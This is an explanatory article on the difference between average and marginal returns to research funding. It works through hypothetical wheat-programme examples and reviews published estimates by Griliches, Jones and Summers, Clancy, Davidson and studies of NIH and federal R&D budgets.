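# Average and marginal returns to research funding, and the logarithmic-returns model

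## What is the difference between the average and the marginal return to research funding?

The average return to a body of research is its total benefit divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the extra benefit from one more dollar, given everything else that funders spend or will spend on the same work. Ministries and foundations that read estimates of returns to research usually want to know whether to give more money. For that they need the marginal return, which can be far below the average and is sometimes above it.

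The distinction matters to anyone who funds research, including donors to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Both kinds of return are harder to estimate in that field than in farming or manufacturing, where economists developed the methods, because the field is young, its inputs are growing fast, and its results have no market price.

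A hypothetical wheat research programme shows how far apart the average and marginal returns can be. Its managers have $10 million, rank proposals by expected benefit per dollar, and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. All sums are in present value, so later benefits are already discounted.

| Project, in the order funded | Cost ($m) | Benefit ($m) | Benefit per dollar | Average return so far |
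|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust-resistant variety | 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Drought-tolerant variety | 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Better seed storage | 2 | 10 | 5 | 11.7 |
| Sowing-date trials | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Soil survey | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Next in the queue: moisture gauge | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.9, if funded |

The five projects cost $10 million and bring $80 million in benefits, so an evaluator would correctly report an average return of $8 per dollar. Another $2 million would bring $2.2 million, not the $16 million a minister might infer from that average. Half of the programme's benefit comes from the rust-resistant variety, which can't be developed a second time.

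Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, which means that each further dollar adds less than the one before. Here it results solely from sensible management. Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* gives the same reason for expecting the marginal return to research and development (R&D) to fall below the average. Funders probably pay for the most promising work first, if they have at least some ability to recognise it.

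### Ratios, rates and elasticities

The table gives benefit-cost ratios, which are discounted benefits divided by discounted costs, both in dollars. Discounting reduces the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At 5% a year, a million dollars that arrives in twenty years is worth about $377,000 today.

Many studies of research report an internal rate of return instead. This is the discount rate at which the discounted benefits exactly equal the cost, so it is the value of *r* that solves

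cost = B₁/(1+*r*) + B₂/(1+*r*)² + B₃/(1+*r*)³ + …

where B₁ is the benefit in the first year, B₂ the benefit in the second, and so on. In the simplest case, which appears in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Economic Returns to Public Agricultural Research* (the USDA is the US Department of Agriculture), a dollar brings in 50 cents every year for ever, and the internal rate of return is 50%. At a discount rate of 5% the same stream is worth $10, so its benefit-cost ratio is 10.

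The internal rate of return and the benefit-cost ratio can rank projects in opposite orders. A dollar that returns $2 after one year has an internal rate of return of 100% and, at a 5% discount rate, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.9. A dollar that returns $20 after twenty years has a rate of only 16% but a ratio of 7.5. High rates also mislead when people read them as ordinary interest. In *Reassessing Research Returns*, Alston and Pardey (2001) calculated that the $1.21 billion the United States invested in public agricultural research in 1980 would have grown to $3 trillion by 2000 at 48% a year, the mean rate in studies of US agriculture as a whole. That is more than twenty years of US agricultural GDP. An internal rate of return treats the benefits as if farmers and consumers could reinvest them at the same high rate, and mostly they cannot. The benefit-cost ratio is therefore safer for comparing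 grants. Either measure can be an average or a marginal figure, so readers have to check which one a study reports.

The link between average and marginal is the elasticity: the percentage rise in benefit that follows from a 1% rise in spending. Write B for total benefit and C for total spending. The average return is B/C, and the marginal return is dB/dC, the slope of the curve that relates benefit to spending. Then

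elasticity = (dB/B) ÷ (dC/C) = (dB/dC) ÷ (B/C) = marginal return ÷ average return

and so the marginal return equals the elasticity times the average return. In the wheat programme, the moisture gauge would raise spending by 20%, from $10 million to $12 million, and benefit by 2.75%, from $80 million to $82.2 million. The elasticity is 2.75 divided by 20, or 0.1375. Multiplied by the average of $8, that gives $1.10, as in the table.

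The identity is useful when a funder knows the average and has reason to believe in a particular elasticity. Suppose the wheat programme had an elasticity of 0.5 at every level of spending. The next dollar would then return $4. Doubling the budget to $20 million would raise the benefit by 41%, to about $113 million, while the average would drop to $5.66 and the return on the next dollar to $2.83. If the elasticity were zero, the next dollar would return nothing, whatever the average. The elasticity can't be worked out from the average alone, so it has to come from other evidence or from an assumption about the shape of the curve. Effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, often assume a logarithmic curve, on which the elasticity falls as the total grows.

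The percentage can also refer to either one year's budget or cumulative resources, meaning everything spent so far. If the wheat programme spent its $10 million evenly over five years, 1% is $20,000 of one year's budget but $100,000 of its cumulative resources. Applying an elasticity estimated for one to the other gives the wrong answer.

Economists who study firms use the same algebra with a different numerator. In *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009), the elasticity equals the marginal product of R&D capital times the ratio of R&D capital to output. R&D capital is the firm's accumulated research spending, less depreciation. *R&D and Productivity* (Mairesse and Sassenou, 1991) rearranges the formula to get the return from the elasticity. The elasticities it collects from comparisons across firms mostly run from about 0.05 to 0.20. Suppose a firm has $100 million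 of yearly output, $20 million of R&D capital and an elasticity of 0.1. One more dollar of R&D capital adds 0.1 × 100/20, or 50 cents, of output a year. If knowledge loses 15% of its value annually, the net return is 35%.

Output in this calculation is everything the firm makes, and most of it comes from workers and machines. The $5 of output per dollar of R&D capital is therefore not the average return to research, and an output elasticity of 0.1 does not imply that the next research dollar is worth a tenth of the average one. If research accounted for $10 million of the firm's output, that benefit would have an elasticity of 1 with respect to R&D capital, and the marginal and average returns would be equal.

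### When the next dollar returns more than the average

The marginal return can be higher than the average. Suppose the wheat programme needs a $6 million greenhouse before it can run any trials, and each trial then costs $2 million and produces $5 million in benefits. After one trial, the programme has spent $8 million for a benefit of $5 million, an average of 63 cents per dollar. An evaluator who looked only at that average would call the programme a failure, even though the next trial would return $2.50 per dollar. After three trials, the average is $1.25 and the marginal return is still $2.50, so the elasticity is 2.

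A critical mass has a similar effect. If a disease forecast works only with data from three regions, the first two regional surveys bring no benefit and the third brings all of it. The average return rises as long as the next dollar returns more than the average, or equivalently, as long as the elasticity exceeds 1, and it falls once the next dollar returns less. In a new field that still has to train people and build equipment, the average return may well still be rising, so a low average so far would be weak evidence against giving the field more money.

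### Four figures that are easy to confuse

In the original programme, past dollars returned $8 each on average. The soil survey, the worst funded project, returns $2 per dollar. The next dollar would go to the moisture gauge and return $1.10.

Writers often fail to distinguish between the last two. The USDA Economic Research Service describes the marginal return as the return on the last dollar invested or the last project funded, which in this programme would be the soil survey's $2. The difference hardly matters when a funder supports hundreds of small projects, because the last one funded and the first one left out are nearly alike, but it can matter a good deal when there are only a few large projects.

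A fourth figure arises when the budget grows but the managers cannot tell good proposals from bad. Suppose they choose by lottery among proposals whose quality is mixed in the same proportions as the five projects they already support. An extra $2 million then buys, on average, $16 million of benefit, so the marginal return to the budget is $8 per dollar, the same as the average return on the existing projects. The loss from a cut also depends on how the managers make it. If they lose $2 million, dropping the soil survey gives up $4 million of benefit, while shrinking all five projects by a fifth may give up as much as $16 million.

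Real funders choose projects better than a lottery would, but worse than a perfect ranking would. Clancy notes that expert reviewers' scores predict the later impact of research, but noisily. From the published estimates, he puts the average return to US R&D at about $5.50 per dollar and the marginal return to government R&D at $2 to $5.12, which would fit a partly accurate ranking. In discussing its definition of the marginal return, the USDA Economic Research Service notes that estimates in practice measure what research managers would earn on another dollar under the constraints they work with. A low estimate may therefore reflect a bad system for choosing projects, even if the field has plenty of good ones left to fund.

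Roseboom (2002), in *A new perspective on underinvestment in agricultural R&D*, tried to estimate the return on the last project funded from real data. In his model, a funder works down a ranking of projects, much as the wheat managers do. From 78 estimated rates of return in developed countries, he took the most common rate, about 20%, as the marginal return, rather than the mean of 65.8% or the median of 38.8%. He reasoned that possible projects become more numerous as returns fall, so funded projects should be most concentrated just above the cutoff. Committees make mistakes and some well-chosen projects fail, which is why 23% of his observations lay below the cutoff and why the lowest return in a portfolio is a poor guide to the marginal return.

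Roseboom's claim that a high mean is no evidence of underinvestment follows from the logic of the ranking and needs no data. His 20% cut-off is much less certain, because it is the peak of a small and uneven sample and depends on committees choosing at least roughly by economic return. Against a required return of 7%, he still concluded that developed countries could profitably have invested about 40% more, but that figure falls to 23% with a cut-off of 15% and rises to 60% with a cut-off of 25%.

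His data also suggest that the list of possible projects changes over time. Agricultural research spending in developed countries grew a great deal between the early 1960s and the early 1980s. He calculated that if the stock of possible projects had stayed the same, the extra money would have pushed the return on the last project below zero. The return did not fall that far because new opportunities had appeared in the meantime. Returns can therefore diminish steeply with extra spending in any one year but hold steady over twenty years, because new knowledge can add projects near the top of the list.

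### Which figure a funder needs

A donor with $2 million is choosing between the wheat programme and a barley programme whose past projects returned an average of $3 per dollar and whose next project would return $2.50 per dollar. If the donor compares averages, they will choose wheat and get $2.2 million of benefit from the moisture gauge, whereas comparing returns on the next dollar would lead them to choose barley and get $5 million. The moisture gauge's benefits exceed its costs, but it is the worse choice because the same money would produce more benefit in the barley programme.

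The same reasoning applies to a manager dividing a fixed budget among branches. Moving money from a branch with a low marginal return to one with a high marginal return raises the total return. It also narrows the gap between the two marginal returns, because a branch's marginal return falls as its funding grows. Once the marginal returns are equal, moving more money no longer raises the total, though the branches' average returns may still be very different.

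A grant's benefit also depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the barley project a year later, the benefit is starting the project a year earlier, plus whatever that foundation does with the $2 million it saves.

The average is the right figure when the decision covers the whole programme. A minister who asks whether the wheat research was worth having should compare $80 million with $10 million. So should a donor who offers to start such a programme, because that donor would be funding all five projects. The average is also the right figure for deciding whether to close a programme. A programme can be worth keeping even though its latest project loses money, in which case the remedy is to drop that project.

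The average used to decide on closure should include only the costs that closure would save. In the greenhouse version of the programme, stopping the trials would not recover the $6 million already spent. After one trial, the average return over all costs is 63 cents per dollar, but each further trial returns $2.50 per dollar of the costs that closure would save. The 63-cent average shows only whether the programme has so far repaid what it cost.

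## What do the usual figures for the return to research measure?

The best-known figures for the return to research are averages, largely because an average spares economists from deciding which discovery led to which benefit.

### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*, set the pattern with a study of hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. As Jones and Summers (2022) describe the method in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Griliches added up several decades of research spending on developing the new seed. He measured the benefits as the value of the extra corn that farmers grew, minus the cost of the extra inputs they needed to grow it. He then converted both totals to a single date, at a discount rate of 10%. Jones and Summers give his central estimate as $7 of benefit in present value for each dollar of research, or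 an internal rate of return of at least 35 to 40%, and note that he thought it conservative.

This calculation doesn't separate the money that produced the first usable hybrids from the money that produced the last small improvements. A funder considering another million dollars for corn breeding in 1958 needed to know what breeders could still find. The next dollar could have returned $10 or nothing, and the calculated return would still have been $7. Jones and Summers explain that economists pool the costs and benefits anyway because many small innovations advance a product together and newer ones replace older ones, so it is hard to say what each contributed.

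Hybrid corn was also a success, and economists rarely write case studies of failures. An evaluator of the wheat programme who studied only the rust-resistant variety would report a return of $20 per dollar instead of $8. Jones and Summers also point to a bias in the other direction. Case studies suit narrow technologies, and the returns to electricity or gene sequencing, for example, may be higher than those in any case study but are very hard to add up.

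Later studies of agricultural research mostly reported internal rates of return, although Griliches doubted the measure was useful for this purpose. *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* puts the median of 2,627 such rates at 37.5% a year, close to the rate for hybrid corn.

### The whole economy as one case study

Jones and Summers avoid selecting only successful projects by treating the entire US economy as a single case. Their costs therefore include failed and duplicated projects. In their measure of benefits, sales that one firm takes from another cancel out, and the long-run path of income reflects discoveries that took decades to pay off.

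Their calculation needs three numbers: *g*, the yearly growth rate of income per person; *s*, the share of GDP that the country spends on innovation; and *r*, the discount rate. They imagine that all innovation stops for ever, and that income per person therefore stops growing. The benefit of innovation is the difference between the growing income and the flat one, and the cost is the innovation spending that the country would have saved by stopping.

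Suppose that income is $100 per person and grows by 1.8% a year, that R&D takes 2.7% of it, and that the discount rate is 5%. The growing income has a present value of 100/(0.05 − 0.018), or $3,125. The flat income is worth 100/0.05, or $2,000, so innovation adds $1,125. R&D spending starts at $2.70 and grows with income, which gives it a present value of 2.70/0.032, or about $84. Dividing $1,125 by $84 gives $13.30 of benefit per dollar. In symbols, the (*r* − *g*) terms cancel and leave

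average return = g/(s × r)

The same formula follows if researchers stop for only one year and then carry on with the same projects. The country saves one year's R&D but reaches every later level of income a year late. It is therefore poorer by *g* per cent in each future year, a loss with a present value of *g*/*r*. The halt delays a whole year's research, the best projects along with the worst, so the calculation does not depend on the quality of the weakest proposals, which a marginal cut would drop.

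The $13.30 depends on several assumptions, and Jones and Summers vary them one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| No change | $13.3 |
| Lower the discount rate to 3.5%, as the UK government does | $19.0 |
| Raise the discount rate to 7%, as the US government does | $9.5 |
| Delay the benefits by 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Delay the benefits by 20 years | $4.9 |
| Credit a third of growth to capital | $8.9 |
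| Add net private investment (4.0% of GDP) to the cost | $5.3 |
| Add all investment that raises capital per worker (6.3% of GDP) to the cost | $4.0 |
| Assume that official statistics understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |
| Count longer lives as a benefit | $15.8 to $31.9 |
| Use growth and R&D for all OECD countries since 2000 | $31.8 |

The largest downward correction that they consider plausible is for capital. A better microprocessor doesn't raise output until someone builds a factory to make it and other firms buy machines that contain it. If new ideas always need new equipment, the equipment belongs in the cost. Delay matters less than one might expect, because about 63% of US R&D is product development, which usually pays off within a few years. The 6.5-year figure is a weighted mean of three years for development, six for applied research and twenty for basic research.

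The formula also attributes all growth to the spending in the denominator. Workers sometimes find better methods during ordinary work, at no cost. Jones and Summers cite a Swedish ironworks whose productivity rose without any formal investment. They conclude that it is difficult to find an average return below $4, but that holds only if free improvements are a small part of growth. If free improvements account for half of growth, the $4.0 in the table becomes $2.

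### From $13 to $5.50

Clancy uses this formula for his estimate of the average return to US R&D. He takes growth of 1.8% and a discount rate of 5%. For the cost, he adds R&D at 2.5% of GDP to net private investment at 4.0%, which makes 6.5%. Then

0.018/(0.065 × 0.05) = 5.54

or about $5.50 per dollar. The dollar in question is a mixture of roughly 38 cents of R&D and 62 cents of investment. That makes the figure hard to compare with Griliches's, since he subtracted the farmers' extra costs from the benefits and divided by research spending alone. On his convention, Clancy's inputs would give $12.80 per dollar of research: a benefit of 36% of a year's GDP, less 4% for investment, divided by 2.5%. Neither convention is wrong, but a reader who sees $5.50 in one place and $13 in another may be looking at the same economy.

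GDP leaves out most of the value of better health. Clancy cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that health gains over the twentieth century were worth between 59% and 126% as much as the gains in income. He leans towards the upper end because GDP misses other benefits too, and so doubles his figure to about $11. The doubling is a judgement, but it falls within the range of Jones and Summers's health corrections, which multiply the return by between 1.19 and 2.39.

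Clancy also recalculated the average for each year, using growth and spending over the preceding 15 years. It peaked at nearly $8 in 1998 and has since fallen to about $4.25. The share of GDP going to R&D and investment fell over the same period, which alone would have raised the average, but growth fell faster. This is suggestive evidence that research has become less productive, but weak evidence about the return on the next dollar, because research affects growth after a long delay and anything else that slows growth, such as a deep recession, also lowers the average.

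Clancy's more recent work puts a value on progress without estimating what it costs. *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (Clancy, 2026) estimates the value of a one-year rise in US growth from 2% to 2.1%. The rise makes each American $90 a year better off, which comes to $765 billion over 25 working years and 340 million people. A matching 5% rise in that year's gain in life expectancy adds 1.8 days per person, worth another $479 billion, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. This rough sum ignores discounting, but Clancy got the same total from a fuller model that includes it. *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), introduces that model as a web tool. The tool projects incomes over 300 years with and without a policy and expresses the gain as cash today.

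To calculate a return from the $1.2 trillion, a funder has to know how much extra research would raise growth by that 5%. By Clancy's figures, the federal government and the private sector together spent about $830 billion on R&D in 2022. If 5% more R&D brought 5% more growth, an elasticity of 1, the cost would be about $42 billion and the return $29 per dollar. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same growth would take about 10% more R&D, and the return would be about $14 per dollar. Both returns are too high because both calculations attribute all growth to R&D and leave out the cost of new equipment, but the difference between them comes entirely from the elasticity.

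### What Jones and Summers expect of the next dollar

Jones and Summers say that their headline figures are averages. They treat the marginal return separately and expect it to be high too, because a firm ranks projects by its own expected profit, while most of the social return goes to customers, imitators and later inventors. If these spillovers are unrelated to profit, the last project the firm funds will earn it little but benefit everyone else as much as the first. The argument is weaker for a ministry or a foundation, which tries to rank proposals by their benefit to society and, to the extent it succeeds, funds the projects with large spillovers first.

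They also doubt that investors can tell good projects from bad ones in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups predicted almost none of the differences in later returns. Research funders who did no better would in effect be choosing projects at random, which would keep the marginal return close to the average.

To put a number on the marginal return, they need a model of how research produces growth. In the simplest one, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and the marginal and average returns are equal. But research effort has risen for decades without raising the growth rate, so they also use a more general equation:

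productivity growth = δ × A^(θ−1) × L^σ

Here A is the level of productivity, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent σ governs crowding at a given moment: at σ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 41%. The exponent θ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. Above zero they make further advances easier, and below zero harder. The model gives

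marginal return ÷ average return = σ / [1 + (σ − θ)(g/r)]

which is the elasticity of total benefit with respect to spending. Steady growth ties the two exponents together, since σ must equal (*g*/*n*)(1 − θ), where *n* is the growth rate of research effort. Jones and Summers set *n* at 2%, the growth rate of the US labour force, and try a range of values for θ.

| θ | σ | Marginal ÷ average | Marginal return per dollar |
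|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.58 | 0.86 | $11.4 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.68 | $9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 | $6.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.28 | $3.7 |

They acknowledge that the literature gives no clear guidance on θ, so the range is wide. Its upper end is doubtful because a σ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Capping σ at 1 limits the marginal return to about $9.50, or 71% of the average.

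All of these dollar figures start from the $13.30 average, which leaves out capital costs. Multiplying Clancy's $5.50 by ratios of 28% to 71% gives a marginal return of about $1.50 to $3.90, which overlaps with his own range for government research.

### An estimate that is both marginal and average

In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, Davidson (2022) estimated for Open Philanthropy that a dollar of R&D does 45 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He variously describes this figure as the return to marginal R&D, the average returns, and the average impact of marginal R&D funding, and the last description is the accurate one. The figure is marginal with respect to total spending, because Davidson compares a world with slightly more R&D in one year to a world without the increase. It is an average across the projects that the extra money would pay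 for, and a particular grant could do much better or much worse.

Davidson begins with a simplified example. An extra $20 billion raises world R&D spending of $2 trillion by 1% for one year. Productivity growth that year is 1.01% instead of 1%, so everyone's income is 0.01% higher from then on. He assumes that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor. The benefit to 8 billion people over 50 years then equals a 10% rise in income for 400 million people for one year. In this example the marginal and average returns are identical, because 1% more spending produces 1% more progress.

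The full calculation reduces the 400 million to 180 million. Davidson attributes only 40% of productivity growth to R&D, assumes that 70% of the gains eventually spread around the world, and multiplies by 1.5 because higher productivity also leads to more equipment. These three factors account for nearly all of the reduction. At 180 million people, it takes about $110 of research to raise one person's income by 10% for a year. A cash gift to someone on $50,000 would have to be $5,000 to do the same, or about 45 times as much, which gives the figure of 45. On the same scale, a dollar given to someone on the world average of roughly $10,000 counts as 5, so the estimate amounts to about $9 of benefit to an average person per dollar of research. It leaves out any harm from research, such as work that makes pathogens more dangerous, and Davidson warns that such harm could reverse the conclusion.

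He adjusts for diminishing returns in two ways. Within a given year, he assumes that the marginal dollar produces 75% as much progress as the average dollar, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. He also assumes that ideas get harder to find, with each doubling of productivity making the next idea about five times as hard to reach. Extra research today therefore uses up some of the easier ideas that later researchers would have found, so its effect on incomes shrinks over time. Together, these adjustments lower his estimate by roughly as much as counting benefits for much longer than 50 years raises it.

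The 75% thus accounts for only part of the gap between marginal and average returns. In Jones and Summers's formula, at their growth and discount rates, Davidson's two exponents (σ = 0.75 and θ = −1.4) make the marginal return about 42% of the average. Historical data on researchers and productivity cannot determine both exponents, because either heavy crowding or fast-rising difficulty would explain why more researchers have not brought faster growth. Davidson therefore picked the 75% and fitted the other exponent to it. He thinks anything from 40% to 100% could be right and says his view rests on little more than intuition.

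## How has the return on the next dollar been measured?

Davidson's 75% is a guess. More detailed data could replace it with a measurement, but they are hard to interpret because funders give more money to the people and fields they expect to do well. A laboratory with twice its neighbour's budget may make twice as many discoveries because of the money or because it was already the better laboratory. Economists therefore look for extra money that arrived for reasons unrelated to the promise of the research. They have found it by studying near misses in grant competitions, the budgeting rules of one large agency, an emergency spending bill and seventy years of American politics.

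### Near misses in grant competitions

When funders pay for applications in order of score, applicants who just succeed and those who just fail are probably about equally good, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, applied it to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of research in the world. According to *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, their data cover all training and standard grant proposals that scientists sent to the NIH between 1980 and 2000. Winning a research grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, a rise of 7%.

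The result implies that an extra paper costs $1.7 million only if the applicants who just missed out did not replace the lost grant. They presumably had some money, because if one paper is a 7% rise, they published about 14 papers in the same five years. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation for the small difference is that scientists who lose an NIH grant find another source of funding. If the losers replaced 80% of what they lost, the winners had only $340,000 more to spend, and the extra paper cost that much. The replacement money would otherwise have gone to somebody else, whose lost work does not appear in the comparison. The study is good evidence about how much a scientist's output depends on one grant, but the return on a bigger NIH budget could be several times higher than one paper per $1.7 million.

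Counting an applicant's papers also misses how funding affects laboratory staff. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university payments to tax records and followed staff in laboratories that had a single main NIH grant. When that grant lapsed for more than 30 days, the probability that a staff member was not working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. Some of the damage from a cut may therefore remain even if the funding is later restored.

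Economists have also used near misses to study small firms. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025), a survey of this work, describes a study by Howell (2017) of the US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme. Firms that won an award were about twice as likely to raise venture capital as firms that just missed one, and they also patented more. The venture capital complicates any calculation of the return, because it funded some of the later inventions and so has to be counted in the cost.

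Clancy bases one of his marginal estimates on two other studies of such programmes. In one, a grant of €1.6 million brought the winning firm about €2 million of value within a few years, on a conservative valuation of its patents. In the other, benefits to other firms raised the total to two to four times what the winner gained. Multiplying €2 million by two to four and dividing by €1.6 million gives $2.50 to $5 per dollar. The multiplier matches Myers and Lanahan's (2022) finding that winners of the Department of Energy's small-business grants captured 25% to 50% of the value of their research. However, the multiplier is the weakest part of the calculation, because spillovers vary widely between technologies and the firms in one study may be unlike those in the other.

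### Money that reaches a field by accident

Comparing whole research areas, instead of individual applicants, avoids much of the trouble with replacement funding. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the NIH's rules to do this. About 180 committees, each expert in one area of science, score the applications, but the money belongs to 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. Each institute has to fund its applications in order of their rank within their own committees. An application ranked fifth in cell signalling therefore competes on equal terms with one ranked fifth in tumour physiology, even if one committee had much stronger applications that year.

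As a result, some areas get more money than others for no scientific reason. In an example from the paper, ten applications to the cancer institute fall close to the cutoff, five from cell signalling and five from tumour physiology, each asking for $2 million. If each had an even chance of success, each area would receive $5 million on average. In fact two cell-signalling applications and three tumour-physiology applications succeed, so cell signalling receives $1 million less than that average and tumour physiology $1 million more. Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, science and year, using the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff.

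They then counted patents by drug and biotechnology firms. Their broader count includes patents that cite any research similar to what the NIH had funded in the area, whoever paid for it. This count would not have risen if public money had merely replaced private money, but an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.4. A comparison that uses all changes in funding, not only windfalls, gives a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it has a greater risk of bias because funding may have gone to areas that already looked promising.

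The paper also reports elasticities, which give the ratio of the marginal return to the average return. For patents that cite NIH-funded work, the windfall estimate is 0.72. An extra $10 million produced 2.3 such patents, compared with an average of about 3.2. For the broader count, the elasticity is 0.44, which probably understates the ratio for the NIH because the average includes many related patents that firms would have filed without any NIH research. The extra patents showed no sign of being lower in quality. For patents on approved drugs and drugs in clinical trials, the elasticity is 0.58.

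Putting a dollar value on the patents takes much bolder assumptions. An extra $10 million in funding led to 0.054 more patents on approved drugs. A drug has about eight patents on average and lifetime sales worth $3.47 billion in present value. If each patent is credited with an eighth of its drug's sales, the extra sales come to $23.4 million, or $2.34 per dollar of funding. If every patent was essential to its drug, the extra sales come to $187 million. Variations on the one-eighth method give $1.39 to $2.78 per dollar. A different method, based on the stock market value of patents, gives about $3, which Azoulay and colleagues think is probably an upper bound.

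They rightly decline to call any of this a rate of return. Sales are not net benefits, because firms have to pay to develop, test and manufacture the drugs. But patients may gain far more than they pay, and much medical research improves treatment without leading to a patent. The windfalls also funded only applications that scientists had already submitted, so the estimate leaves out anyone whom a lasting increase would have drawn into the field.

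### A sudden rise in the budget

In 2009 the NIH received an unexpected budget increase from the US government's stimulus after the financial crisis. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared publications from research funded by this money with publications from research funded by the normal budget. The stimulus research did between 7% and 43% worse, depending on the measure. A marginal dollar thus achieved 57% to 93% as much as an average one.

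This is the most direct evidence on the gap between marginal and average returns, because it compares both kinds of project on the same measures within the same agency. Its main weakness is that publications are only a step towards the benefits that funders want. If the few most valuable discoveries are concentrated among the top-ranked projects, the gap in benefits could be wider than the gap in papers. A sudden increase in funding may also have different returns from a planned, gradual one. Universities have no time to train people for it, which would make it less productive. But it can fund good proposals that narrowly missed out in earlier rounds, and a permanent increase would soon use those up.

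### Changes in national budgets

None of these designs can trace a discovery's effects on the rest of the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to do so by examining what happened to US total factor productivity after Congress changed research budgets. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

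They identified 257 changes in research funding at five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019, counting each year in which an agency's funding rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5%. For each change, they read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had acted. They excluded 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, including the NIH stimulus money, because a recession itself affects later productivity. (This matters less for Park, Lee and Kim, since the recession affected both of the groups they compared.) Congress made most of the remaining changes to pursue goals such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

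Fieldhouse and Mertens found that after a rise in non-defence research funding, productivity changed little for several years and then climbed slowly. An increase that raised the government's R&D capital by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%, and the effect was clearest after 8 to 15 years. Part of the gain seems to have come through schools, roads and utilities that state and local governments built in the same period. Excluding that part reduces the effect to 0.11%, an elasticity of 0.11. Government R&D capital averaged 6.6% of GDP, so another dollar of it adds roughly 0.11/0.066, or $1.67, to output each year. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates, from several methods, run from 140% to 210% a year. ITIF (2024), a US technology-policy think tank, reports a higher range of 150% to 300%, which comes from an earlier draft of the paper. The results for defence research are inconclusive.

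A return of 170% looks far above any average. In the draft of their 2026 article, Fieldhouse and Mertens set it beside the 67% a year that Jones and Summers's formula gives for all US R&D, and the 55% that Bloom and colleagues (2013) estimated for private R&D. They show that the three numbers can all hold if defence research, about a quarter of the total, returns around 10%. They also warn that the methods differ, and one difference changes the ranking. In Jones and Summers's calculation, a dollar of research brings in 67 cents every year for ever. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's, R&D capital loses 16% of its value annually, so the extra output fades. At a 5% discount rate:

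67% for ever: 0.67/0.05 = about $13 per dollar

171%, fading by 16% a year: 1.71/(0.05 + 0.16) = about $8 per dollar

On this rough conversion, the marginal return is about 60% of the average, or 50% to 75% across the full range of 140% to 210%. The conversion assumes that benefits begin at once and fade at exactly the assumed rate, and it compares non-defence government research with all research. It is still fairer than comparing 171% with 67% directly.

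The estimate also depends heavily on the space programme, because most of the extra non-defence money in the sample went to NASA, so it may not apply to medical grants. It comes from one country over seventy years. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy suggests that politicians may also spend more when a technology looks ready to advance. For example, the Soviet launch of Sputnik alarmed Congress but also showed that satellites worked. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to allow for this by controlling for the share prices of high-technology, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise when investors see new opportunities.

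Dyèvre (2024) studied the same question at the level of individual firms. According to Clancy, Dyèvre matched firms to government agencies by the kinds of patents they held. For example, a maker of solar panels counted as exposed to Department of Energy research mainly in years when the department was patenting solar technology. In just over 7,000 observations, a 1% increase in relevant government R&D was associated with about 0.024% higher productivity five years later.

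Clancy compares Dyèvre's estimate with a simple benchmark. If research causes all growth, 1% more research in one year should raise that year's growth from 1.8% to 1.818%, leaving productivity 0.018% higher. Dyèvre's estimate is a third larger, even though it covers only government research, which has averaged 46% of US R&D since 1947. Adjusted for that share, the benchmark is about 0.008%, and a government research dollar appears to be worth three average ones. But if the extra funding lasted for all five years, the benchmark rises to about 0.041%, and the government dollar is worth about 0.6 of an average one. Clancy advises against taking the exercise too seriously. Dyèvre's result supports the view that government research raises productivity but does not establish the ratio of marginal to average returns.

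### Clancy's range

Clancy combines studies of particular programmes to estimate that an extra dollar of government R&D returns $2 to $5.12, or 36% to 93% of his $5.50 average for all research.

| Evidence | Marginal return per dollar | Share of $5.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug sales after NIH windfalls | $2 to $3 | 36% to 55% |
| Small-business grants, with spillovers | $2.50 to $5 | 45% to 91% |
| NIH stimulus research, relative to normal research | $3.14 to $5.12 | 57% to 93% |

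Clancy gets the top of this range, $5.12, by multiplying his average of $5.50 by 93%, the most favourable ratio from Park, Lee and Kim. The $5.12 is therefore not a separate measurement of dollars, and dividing it by $5.50 only returns the 93%. If his average were $10, the same ratio would make the top of the range $9.30.

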